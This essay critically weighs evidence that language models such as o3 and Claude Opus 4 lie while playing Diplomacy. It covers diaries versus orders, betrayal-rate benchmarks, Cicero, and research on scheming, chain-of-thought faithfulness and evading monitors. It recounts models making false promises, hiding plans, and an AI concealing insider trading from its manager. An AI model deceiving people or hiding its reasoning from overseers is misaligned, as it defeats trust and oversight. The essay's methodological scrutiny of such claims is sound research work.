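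Careful organisers can prevent some of these problems. *MINDGAMES* (2026) sets out a schedule in which each model plays every seat or role, and meets each opponent, equally often. Its schedules still leave a margin of error of 18 percentage points after 30 games of one type and 10 points after 96 games of another. In their later benchmark, Duffy and colleagues instead fixed both the country and the opponents.

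No schedule can correct for highlights picked after the games are over. The 15 runs had 105 places, each with a model's messages, orders and diary to search. If a dramatic kind of betrayal turns up by chance in only one place out of a hundred, there is still a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one among 105. An editor who looks for any striking behaviour, rather than one particular kind, will almost certainly find something. The episode may be genuine, but a reader can't use it to work out how often the model behaves that way.

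### Anecdotes as evidence

Researchers have had a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users would not want. Bluffing in Diplomacy isn't scheming in this sense, but some of the best-known evidence for scheming also consists of a few remarkable transcripts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In the most famous episode, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Observers recorded such moments without working out how often a fitting pair of signs would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented all the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim's signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was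 a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see the same weaknesses in the evidence on scheming. One of their examples is a widely repeated story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The full transcript is not public. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a striking case also say how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

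They also object to studies that put a model under heavy pressure and then treat its response as a natural tendency. In one such study, researchers told the model that nothing mattered except its goal. The same objection applies to the published Diplomacy prompt, which includes the line "Nothing else will do". A count of broken promises also needs a baseline, as Washoe's signs did, because models break some promises simply by writing invalid orders.

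One reply to this critique is that anecdotes are enough when the worry is about the worst case, because a single failure shows that failure is possible and nobody needs to know the exact rate before taking precautions. Some of the criticised researchers had claimed only that such failures were possible. In a study where a model traded on inside information and hid it from its manager, the researchers called the result an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely such behaviour was.

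Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to risks but say that a single case may be a fluke. In their example, a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of such calls would show which. They add that capability without propensity is less dangerous, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

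The tennis example is a good objection to ambiguous cases, such as an Italian army that holds when it should have supported an attack, but it is weaker when an accident is unlikely. If a model writes in its diary that it will mislead Germany, sends Germany a false promise and then attacks, repetition adds little to the proof that it can deceive. Those who defend anecdotes are right about this narrow claim. But anecdotes don't establish what o3 or Claude usually does, as Summerfield and colleagues argue, and most of the headlines about the June games made claims about usual behavior.

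*Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that laboratory experiments do not show how common scheming is, and calls for more evidence on how likely models are to scheme, not just whether they can. It still concludes that the research so far points to worrying behaviour, and suggests that later studies test specific hypotheses.

The June games suggest two good hypotheses, that o3 often betrays its allies and that Claude Opus 4 rarely does. Because both models are now named in advance, new games would avoid the problem of picking the best of 18. Miller recommends calculating beforehand how many trials a comparison needs. If one model betrays an ally in 60 per cent of games and the other in 20 per cent, about 20 games for each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. If the rates were 60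 and 40 per cent, each model would need nearly 100 games.

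## Reading lies in the transcripts

New games could show how often o3 and Claude Opus 4 break their promises, but no one could tell from the orders alone which broken promises were lies. The harness produces three records of each turn: the messages a model sends, the diary entry it writes after negotiating, and its orders. Comparing them rules out many explanations for a broken promise.

### Comparing the message, the diary and the orders

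Suppose a model has promised to support an ally's attack. The table shows how the other two records change the meaning of that message.

| Diary entry | Orders | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| plans to give the support | support the attack | a promise made and kept |
| plans to attack the ally | attack the ally | a lie |
| plans to attack the ally | support the attack | a lie, followed by a change of mind |
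| plans to give the support | attack the ally | a change of mind after the diary entry |
| plans to give the support | contain a faulty support order, so the unit holds | a mistake |
| leaves out the promise | leave the unit where it is | unclear: the model may have forgotten the promise or dropped it on purpose |

Even the second row doesn't quite prove a lie, because the model writes the diary entry after it sends the message. In their benchmark games, Duffy and colleagues allowed three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders. A model could make a sincere promise in the first round, receive alarming news in the second, and then write in its diary that it will attack. To show that it was lying from the start, a reader needs an earlier sign of the plan, such as the previous turn's diary or a message to someone else.

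The May game contains a message of that second kind. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Italy, accepted Russian proposals to act together against Austria in the same turn that it attacked Austria at Trieste. If Claude accepted the proposals before it last reassured Austria about their pact, the reassurance was a lie. The report doesn't give the order of the messages, so Claude could have changed its mind partway through the turn. But even without the diary, its agreement with Russia makes a lie the more likely explanation.

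### Mistakes that look like betrayals

The map also explains why Claude twice broke a promise in the same game to support o3's attack on Warsaw from Rumania. A unit can only support an attack on a province it could enter itself, and Rumania does not border Warsaw, so no legal order could have kept the promise. o3 accepted it two years in a row without noticing the problem. The second broken promise looked deliberate because of Claude's talks with Turkey, and the software that analysed the game gave both episodes its top score of 10. Claude may have known that the support was impossible and offered it because the offer required nothing of it, which would be deception. A shared misreading of the map is more likely, since o3 made the same error and had good reason to avoid it.

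Vague promises cause a different kind of false alarm. In spring 1901 Qwen3, playing Austria, told Italy that its fleet in Trieste would remain defensive as long as the Italian army in Venice stayed put. Claude, playing Italy, kept the army there. The Austrian fleet sailed to Albania, and the software scored the move as a betrayal, at 9.5 out of 10. Albania is a common first move for Austria, because the fleet can reach Greece from there. The move doesn't seem to have been an attack on Italy, since it took the fleet away from the Italian border and left Trieste open to the army in Venice.

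The evidence of a lie is much stronger in a third episode. In spring 1912 o3 told Italy that its orders were already set and that it would withdraw its army from Galicia to Silesia. It asked Italy to show good faith by keeping Italian units out of Galicia, Bohemia and Budapest that turn. It also assured Russia that the army was leaving for Silesia, but then moved it into Budapest.

A faulty order can't explain this, because the order was legal and the army moved. It also isn't obvious that o3 misread the map, since its messages to Italy named both Silesia and Budapest. Deception explains both its promise to Italy and its request that Italy stay out of the province it then took. o3 could instead have changed its mind after writing to Italy, but then the request would have been a very lucky coincidence. A diary entry from the previous turn that mentioned Budapest would make the case for deception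 almost complete.

### The coalition against Gemini

The most widely retold game of the June series is less well documented than the May game. Outside the subscriber-only part of Duffy's article, the fullest account is *Will Gemini try to outsmart his opponents, or will o3 stab Claude*, on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's loyal ally, but o3 persuaded it to join by promising a four-way draw. o3 then quickly betrayed and eliminated Claude, and won the game. According to dev.ua, the promised draw was impossible because one country must win.

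Every's newsletter describes what is apparently the same game, in which o3 led a "stop Germany coalition" against Gemini. It adds that o3 was secretly protecting Germany from elimination, but doesn't mention Claude or the draw. Firstpost mentions the draw but doesn't say which Claude model was playing.

| Reported step | Accounts that include it | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini comes close to winning | Every, dev.ua | the number of centres each power held, by year |
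| o3 organises a coalition | Every, dev.ua | o3's messages to the other members |
| o3 secretly protects Germany | Every | o3's orders and diary |
| Claude leaves Gemini for the promise of a draw | dev.ua, Firstpost | o3's offer, Claude's reply, and Claude's last messages to Gemini |
| o3 eliminates Claude | dev.ua, Firstpost | both models' orders |
| o3 wins | all three | the final position |

dev.ua and Firstpost agree, but that adds little evidence because both were retelling Duffy's article. None of the three accounts quotes o3's offer, Claude's answer or the orders. Every's newsletter also links to a video in which Duffy analyses one game, but it doesn't say which. The story is therefore best treated as the organisers' account of a game they watched. It is probably right in outline but can't support fine distinctions about motive.

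One such distinction is whether o3 lied to Claude about the draw. If o3 knew the software did not allow draws, or never meant to accept one, the offer was a lie. But the published prompts do not mention draws, so o3 may have believed, as Claude apparently did, that one was possible. It could then have made the offer sincerely and attacked later, when it saw it could win alone. Its diary entry from the turn of the offer would probably show which happened.

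The accounts of Claude's elimination include a promise and an attack but no statement of what o3 intended in between. The press quoted a diary line about misleading Germany, but that line concerns the deception of Gemini, and Firstpost places it in a different game from the one with the draw.

It is also unclear whether Claude betrayed Gemini. Under the official rules, every surviving power shares in a draw, so it matters which four powers o3 meant. If Gemini was one of them, Claude may have thought it was stopping a runaway leader and then making peace with everyone, including its old ally. If Gemini was not, Claude had agreed to help destroy that ally. Every's claim on Product Hunt that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone is consistent only with the first version, and only if Claude was open with Gemini about changing sides.

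### Four explanations of Claude's conduct

Observers have taken the coalition game as a sign that Claude is honest, is naive about draws, plays badly, or prefers peace. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would produce somewhat different evidence in a full set of records.

| Explanation | What Claude would write in its diary | What Claude would order |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its word | that it has seen a profitable attack but will honour its promise | attacks on powers to which it has promised nothing |
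| It believes a draw is possible | that a shared draw is one of its goals | sound attacks until a draw seems near, then few or none |
| It plays badly | plans that overlook attacks that would succeed | missed captures, even against open enemies |
| It prefers peace | that it has seen a way to win but would rather end the war | no attacks even on powers to which it has promised nothing |

The coalition story gives little support to the first explanation, because in that story Claude left an ally, and it fits the second best. dev.ua writes that the hope of a non-violent end to the conflict blinded Opus, an account that combines a false belief about the rules with a preference for peace. Both could be true, since a player who badly wants a draw has more reason to believe someone who offers one.

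The game is also weaker evidence of bad play than it first appears. If Gemini was about to reach 18 centres, staying loyal to Gemini would have meant losing, so Claude was right to join the coalition even if no draw was possible. Any mistake came afterwards, when Claude left itself open to o3, and judging it requires knowing the positions on the board. Claude trusted o3 too much if it had moved the units guarding their border, but it may have had no good defence if it had left them in place and was outnumbered.

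Researchers could easily test some of these explanations by replaying a saved position. They could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the game cannot end in a draw. If Claude then turned down o3's offer and played to win, a false belief about the rules would explain most of its behaviour. Researchers could also ask Claude to name the strongest attack available, without having to order it. If Claude named a good attack but did not order it in normal play, it could see the opportunity and passed it up for some other reason.

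To distinguish honesty from a preference for peace, we need a different position, where Claude can attack either a power it has a pact with or one it has no agreement with. If it attacked only the power it had no agreement with, it would be keeping its word while still trying to win. If it attacked neither, a preference for peace would be the better explanation. The public accounts of the June games don't describe such a choice, although Claude must have faced it often.

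### Whether a diary shows intent

Duffy added the diaries to help the models play. A model writes each entry on request, and the entry may differ from the reasoning that led to the model's orders. For o3, the diary is still the closest record available, because OpenAI does not release the model's raw reasoning.

An entry can also be wrong about the past. When o3 wrote that Germany "was deliberately misled", it was describing something it had already done. A model that rereads its old messages and orders may infer from the conflict between them that it had planned to mislead Germany, even if it only changed its mind. People also explain their past behaviour this way. The rest of the entry, about exploiting Germany's collapse, is easier to check because it is a plan, and o3's next orders would show whether o3 followed it.

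In 2025 several teams studied the related question of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. By the same reasoning, an innocent diary entry is weak evidence that a model had no plan to deceive.

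Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish reasoning that explains an answer after the fact from reasoning that a model needs to reach the answer. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. On harder tasks that required written reasoning, the models they tested struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

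The diary falls somewhere between these two kinds of reasoning. The model relies on it to remember its promises, so a deception that lasts many turns, such as o3's false alliance with Germany in the newsletter, would be hard to keep up without notes. But a model could see an undefended centre and take it without writing about it first.

An incriminating entry is stronger evidence than an innocent one. The diary is private and a confession gains the model nothing in the game, so the model has no obvious reason to invent one, except as role-play. Researchers can also check whether the entries predict what a model does. Suppose a model writes in its diary that it will keep 100 of its promises and break another 100. If it breaks 10 of the first group and 90 of the second, the diary contains information about its plans. If it breaks about 10 in each group, the entries about betrayal mostly don't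 reflect its plans.

A stricter test would be to change the diary. Researchers could stop a game just before the orders, replace "I will attack Austria" with "I will support Austria", and let the model continue from there many times. If its orders usually changed too, the entry was helping to determine the move, but if they stayed the same, the decision came from something other than the entry. The harness already allows this experiment because it can replay a single phase repeatedly.

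### The objection that the models are playing a character

A different objection is that the models cannot deceive in any real sense and that viewers read human motives into their text. Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, call the project a "technological Rorschach test" and argue that the games reveal more about us than about the models. They say people mistake "parameter optimization" for betrayal and constraints from training for loyalty.

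This is a useful warning about words such as "ruthless" and "pacifist", though Lacort and Alfaro don't quite follow it themselves. In the same article, they describe o3 as Machiavellian and say that it shows the ruthless efficiency prized in Silicon Valley. But their argument does not rule out deception by o3. A chess program also only calculates, and it still sets traps that its opponents fall into. Whether o3 misled Italy about Budapest depends on what it wrote, what it did and how the two were connected, not on whether it had feelings about Italy.

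Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a more careful version of the objection in *Role play with large language models*. They suggest describing a chatbot as a system that plays a character, so that we can discuss what the character believes or wants without attributing human beliefs to the system. On this description, o3 played a scheming statesman because the prompt called for one and it had learned from human writing how such people behave.

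The June games provide some evidence for this. Every reports that R1's personality changed with its country, as one would expect from an actor given different parts. The harness that Duffy and colleagues describe also gives each model goals specific to its power, so the country may affect more than the position on the board. Role-play might extend to the diary too. A model writing the private journal of a cunning diplomat may confess to a deception because such journals usually contain confessions.

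Even so, an ally that believes the character's promise leaves its border open and loses its centres, whether or not the model is only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that a system that only plays a dangerous character can still do real harm if it is able to act. The role-play objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that o3 can deceive. It does more to weaken claims about what o3 is like in general, because a part that a war game calls for may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone asks it for tax advice.

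Experiments could measure how much the role a model is given affects its lying. Researchers could keep the rules and the map but remove the powers' names and the language of war, or tell every model to play a diplomat known for keeping promises. If o3 still lied at the same rate, the role would explain little. If the lies nearly disappeared, the role would explain most of what viewers took for o3's disposition. The difference between o3 and Claude would still need explaining, though, if both had received the same prompt. Perhaps they interpret the same role differently, which would itself be a difference in disposition.

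### Cicero and the human players who labelled their lies

Researchers had a similar dispute about Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta announced in 2022. Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous people, scored more than twice its opponents' average, and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. It sent an average of 130 messages per game. On its website, Meta credits Cicero's strength partly to its "use of honesty", and Meta's researchers described the program's dialogue in their paper as largely honest and helpful.

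Meta had an unusually good basis for a claim like this, because Cicero's planned moves were on record before it wrote any messages. A separate planning program chose the moves and passed them to a language model, which wrote messages based on them. o3 wrote its diary only after negotiating. One of the researchers said that Cicero never intentionally backstabbed anyone, because its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, although it sometimes changed its plans later.

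Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI Deception*, after reading transcripts of the games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. The argument has the same form as the one about Claude and Trieste, except that here the order of the messages is known.

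Meta's account could still be right about most of Cicero's messages. A program can almost always match its messages to its current plan and still deceive someone in a few important cases. Cicero also made promises but would drop them as soon as its planner found something better. A partner who hears "I will support you" takes it as a commitment, and may end up no better off than if Cicero had lied.

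For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They translated the messages into a formal notation that separates concrete moves from general talk. Cicero usually outplayed the humans but had trouble with deception and persuasion. They describe its communication as more "transactional" than that of top human players, who rely on building alliances. Cicero did deceive people, but deception does not seem to be the main reason it won, and the same may be true of o3.

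None of these methods records what a player intended when sending a message. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) recorded this directly. Players recruited from the Diplomacy community labelled each message as true or a lie when they sent it, and the recipients labelled whether they believed it. The study collected 17,289 messages, and the two labels have four possible combinations.

| | Recipient believes the message | Recipient suspects a lie |
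|---|---|---|
| Sender means it | honest and trusted | honest but doubted |
| Sender is lying | a successful lie | a lie that fails |

The labels separate lying from successful deception, which readers often confuse when they have only the transcripts. Even though the players were experienced and the game is famous for lying, senders marked only about 5 per cent of their messages as lies. A recipient who believed every message would therefore be right about 95 per cent of the time, but would still fall for every lie. Good liars write mostly true messages, so a model that sends hundreds of honest messages may be preparing to lie.

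Peskov and colleagues also trained a program to predict lies from the wording, the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players. It did nearly as well as the human recipients, but they missed most of the lies.

The players' labels are also self-reports, but players usually know when they have just decided to lie, and these players had no obvious reason to hide it from the researchers. Language models may be less reliable about themselves. Researchers could still have each model label every message as truthful or a lie when sending it, and ask the recipient whether it believes the message. Comparing those labels with the orders would answer many of the questions about Claude and o3 that the June accounts leave open. However, asking a model before every message whether it is lying might prompt it to lie.

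## Repeated games under controlled conditions

After the June 2025 games, several of the people who had built them used the software for a more systematic study. Duffy and colleagues posted a first version in August 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. Each benchmarked model played 20 games as the same country against the same opponents, whereas the line-ups in June had varied. The study is a fair test of whether o3 plays well, but only an indirect test of whether it wins by deceit. It contains very little about Claude.

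### One country, one opponent and a score

In each benchmark game, the model under test played France and six copies of Devstral-Small played the other powers. Devstral-Small is a Mistral model small enough to run on a home computer. A game stopped after the game year 1925 if nobody had won. The country and the opponents were the same for every model tested, so they can't explain why one model scored higher than another.

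Duffy and colleagues gave each game a score:

game score = *Y*<sub>alive</sub> + *SC* + **1**<sub>winner</sub> × (*Y*<sub>max</sub> − *Y*<sub>win</sub>)

*Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year the model is eliminated, or the final year if it survives, and *SC* is the number of supply centres it holds at that point. **1**<sub>winner</sub> is 1 if the model wins and 0 otherwise, so the last term is a bonus for winning early. The published averages make sense only if the formula counts years from 1900, which makes *Y*<sub>max</sub> 25.

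If France takes its eighteenth centre in 1917, it scores 25 + 18 + (25 − 17) = 51. If it instead reaches 1925 with 12 centres, it scores 25 + 12 = 37. If it is eliminated in 1910, it scores 10.

The score mostly measures survival and growth. France gets 43 points for winning in 1925 with 18 centres, just one more than for finishing with 17, although the models are told in the prompt that nothing short of 18 will do. A model that made peace with everyone and stayed at ten centres would still get 35. The score also doesn't distinguish centres gained by lying from those gained through honest alliances or better orders.

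### Six models close together at the top

The preprint's appendix gives average scores for 12 models. The AAAI version has only a chart.

| Model | Average score over 20 games |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
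| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

o3's average is what it would have scored by surviving to 1925 with about 16 centres every time, though its actual results were probably a mixture of outright wins and much smaller empires. Gemma's average corresponds to between four and five centres, when France starts with three.

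Duffy and colleagues don't say what the ± means, but the figures are probably half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, because this matches the p-value of 0.79 they report for o3's lead over Kimi-K2. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. On this reading, the standard errors are 3.1/1.96 ≈ 1.6 and 3.7/1.96 ≈ 1.9. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.6² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.5, and o3's lead of 0.65 points gives a p-value of 0.79. If the ± figures were standard errors, the p-value would be 0.89, and if they were standard deviations, it would be 0.55.

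On that reading, o3's true average in this set-up probably lies between 38 and 44. o3 came first, but the data don't clearly separate it from any of the next five models. It leads Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model with no reputation for deception, by 3.1 points (p ≈ 0.13). Its 5.8-point lead over Qwen3-235B is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.002).

The interval implies that o3's score in a single game typically differed from its average by about seven points, more than the gap between o3 and Qwen3-235B.

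Duffy and colleagues also compared their scores with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correlation was 0.65, which suggests that much of what the benchmark measures is general ability.

### Claude's missing score

Duffy and colleagues list Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models they evaluated, but none of the three is in the table of scores. They say they benchmarked 13 models and the table has 12 rows, so it might have left one out. However, those 12 rows reproduce the reported correlation with Chatbot Arena, so the correlation was probably calculated from them alone.

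The closest thing to a Claude score is a chart in Duffy's August 2025 article for Every, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*. It covers 20 games in which various models played France against weaker opponents, apparently in the same set-up, with both plain and more aggressive prompts. o3 led overall, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that can read very long inputs did best with the plain prompts.

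With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 apparently outscored o3. This counts against the idea that Claude models in general play Diplomacy badly, and it fits poorly with the story that they lose because they are too nice. But the best-known stories from June concern Opus 4, and the text gives no figures, so Sonnet 4's lead may be no larger than the margin of error. An honest player could also do well against six copies of Devstral-Small and badly against o3, which is better at exploiting a partner's trust.

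One of the study's graphs shows that, as most models gained centres, they labelled more of the other powers as enemies. Opus 4 was the only exception, and Every writes that it "actually softened with strength". This fits the June description of Claude as a player that prefers peace, but the study does not show whether Opus 4 also attacked the other powers less often.

### Taking away the messages

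Duffy and colleagues reran the benchmark without messages for o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If o3 won because its messages led rivals into mistakes, it should lose some of its advantage when players can't exchange messages.

| Version of the game | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full-press (with messages) | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| No-press (without messages) | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

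o3's lead grew when the messages disappeared. That sits badly with the claim that talk was its special strength, and suggests that it was simply better than Kimi-K2 at moving armies and fleets. Other results from the study point the same way. Most models made more invalid orders as they gained units, but o3 and o3-pro, a version that spends longer reasoning, made hardly any more. A model that can direct 15 units without muddling them has a large advantage even if it never deceives anyone.

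Duffy and colleagues suggest another explanation: despite its reputation for deception, o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies because it was on good terms with them, and it did better once it had no "negotiated obligations". Other powers rated o3 much more favourably than Kimi-K2, even though o3 usually had a large army.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. A skilled deceiver also needs good relationships, so we can't tell from o3's popularity whether it was honest. To find out, Duffy and colleagues would have to compare o3's promises with its orders, which they did not do.

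The change in o3's lead may also be due to chance. One p-value being below 0.05 and the other far above it does not show that the two leads differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.5 with them. The leads of 3.1 and 0.65 points differ by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. A difference that large could easily occur even if messages had no effect on o3's lead (p ≈ 0.4). Scores are noisier in full-press games, where even a lead of 3.1 points would not have been statistically significant.

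Messages may also have helped Kimi-K2 more than they hindered o3. Duffy and colleagues report the gap between the two models but not their separate no-press scores, so a gain for Kimi-K2 or a loss for o3 could account for the change. Kimi-K2 bullied weak neighbours, and in these games it faced six weak opponents, all copies of Devstral-Small.

The choice of opponent also affects how useful deception is. In the earlier example, Austria's betrayal worked because Turkey believed the promise and moved its army out of Bulgaria. Many small models leave more than half of their units in place each turn. A player has fewer chances to gain by lying to a neighbour that seldom moves, so o3's skill at deception, if it has any, may have helped it less against Devstral-Small than against Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude.

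In one game that the preprint describes, o3, playing Russia, gained a great deal by talking to Kimi-K2, which played Turkey. In autumn 1903 o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centres, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although Duffy and colleagues think it could have defended itself. o3 took Constantinople, then moved to capture Ankara, and by autumn 1905 it had eliminated Turkey. In its last messages it offered Turkey an "honourable exit" if the Turkish fleet disbanded, and a promise that Turkey would not be "pestered in any future games". o3 could not keep that promise, because the harness gives a model no memory of earlier games.

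Duffy and colleagues chose this game to show how meekly Kimi-K2 behaves towards a stronger opponent, so we can't infer from it how often o3 does such things. They don't print o3's diary, so we can't rule out that o3 meant to respect the ceasefire when it offered it. But the game shows that o3 could talk a capable model out of a centre. The no-press comparison is evidence only against the stronger claim that talk is the main reason o3 wins.

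### How the study counts broken promises

Duffy and colleagues measured betrayal rates for Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Mistral-Small. The study has no betrayal rate for o3 or any Claude model, the two sides of the story that made the June games famous. Of the four models measured, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 were on Every's list of entrants.

The researchers tracked eight games for each model. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the messages the tracked model had sent as France, picked out the promises, sorted them into four types and gave each a confidence score. Where there were several possible promises, they kept only the one with the highest score. A second copy of GPT-4o compared that promise with France's next orders and marked it as kept or broken.

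The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. The table shows how often each model broke each type of promise, with that type's share of the model's promises in brackets.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
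| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

The models break promises at different rates partly because they promise different things. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join an attack, a type that all four models usually broke. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40 per cent of them. The difference in mix accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

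How aggressive a model sounded was a poor guide to whether it kept its promises. In a separate analysis of 20 games per model, Duffy and colleagues used a program that detects emotion in text to score the aggression in each model's messages. Kimi-K2 was aggressive from early in the game and Qwen3 became more so, while Gemini and Mistral-Small stayed mild throughout. Yet in the table, Mistral-Small broke about 46 per cent of its promises, slightly more than Qwen3 at 44 per cent.

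Eight games per model is a small sample, and Duffy and colleagues give no margins of error for the rates. They call this part of the analysis preliminary.

The judges are a larger source of doubt. To check their reliability, the researchers gave 50 messages to three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings. The copies agreed 84 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.5. This implies that the copies would have agreed 68 per cent of the time by chance. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Duffy and colleagues don't report any comparison with human judges.

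The instructions to the judges make false reports of broken promises likely. The first judge must count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. If France writes to Italy, "Let's attack Munich together", and sensibly calls off the attack when Italy refuses, the judge may record a broken promise. The same can happen when France promises something on a condition that Italy doesn't meet. The second judge must mark each promise as kept or broken. It can classify a broken promise as opportunistic, strategic, made under pressure or chaotic, but not as a mistake.

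### How much of the betrayal rate is error or habit

Invalid orders made up 6 to 14 per cent of the total. A unit given an invalid order holds its position, which breaks a promise to attack or give support but keeps a promise to stay away.

Errors at that average rate would explain only a small part of the broken support promises. Kimi-K2 broke 72 per cent of the support promises it made. If 14 per cent failed because the order was invalid, it must have broken 67 per cent of the rest for some other reason, since 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.67 ≈ 0.72.

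Supporting another power's unit is probably harder than giving most other orders, because the harness leaves it off the list of possible orders. In the preprint, Duffy and colleagues say that models rarely use support orders and that these are "frequently invalid" when they do. They don't give the error rate for supporting an ally. If it were as high as 50 per cent, Kimi-K2 would have broken about 44 per cent of the support promises that didn't fail through error, and error would explain most of its broken support promises.

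Habit may account for even more broken promises than invalid orders do. With the plain prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59 per cent of the time. A model that held that often, regardless of what it had promised, would break most of its promises to attack or support without writing an invalid order or meaning to deceive anyone. Duffy and colleagues also found that models tend to be influenced by their own earlier orders, and a model that repeats those orders will often break the promises it has made for the current turn. They found that leaving the order history out of the prompt improved the models' play.

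Passive play could also explain why all four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of defence and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", because models keep the promises that limit them least. But a model that mostly held its units would produce the same pattern without any such understanding. Holding is enough to keep a promise of neutrality, while a promise to attack requires a particular order at the right time.

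Broken promises of neutrality are therefore the best evidence in the table that a model acted against its word. To break such a promise, a model usually has to interfere somewhere it said it would not, and a faulty order seldom causes that. Broken promises of defence are less clear evidence, because the judge's instructions group promises to protect someone with non-aggression pacts. The models broke between 10 and 30 per cent of their neutrality promises, compared with 35 to 51 per cent of their promises overall. Some of these cases may be honest changes of mind, which the method can't separate from lies.

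Gemini and Kimi-K2 still differ on this narrower measure. Kimi-K2 broke its neutrality promises nearly three times as often as Gemini, which passivity cannot easily explain. So the study gives some evidence that models differ in how reliably they keep their promises, though it comes from few games and an unreliable judge.

The method can also miss betrayals. In another game from the preprint, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2 told Italy to pull back two armies or face invasion, and offered talks on a demilitarised zone if it complied. According to Duffy and colleagues, Italy complied fully. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 attacked Rome from Tuscany, where it had placed an army as part of the deal. The second judge checks a promise only against the orders that immediately follow it, so it would have missed this betrayal unless Kimi-K2 had repeated its assurances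 just before the attack.

Researchers could estimate how much of the betrayal rate is due to chance by comparing each promise with the same model's orders from a similar position in a different game. Those orders can't be a response to the promise. If 60 per cent of the support promises looked broken in this comparison, a rate of 72 per cent with the orders from the same game would be much less striking.

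### What aggressive instructions change

Duffy and colleagues wanted the models to order their units to hold less often, so they rewrote the prompt three times, more forcefully each time. The table shows the effect on Mistral-Small.

| Prompt | Typical instruction | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | holds "tend to be wasted orders" | 58.9% |
| First revision | support your own attacks first, then your allies' moves | 45.8% |
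| Second revision | even a failed move forces enemies to defend | 40.8% |
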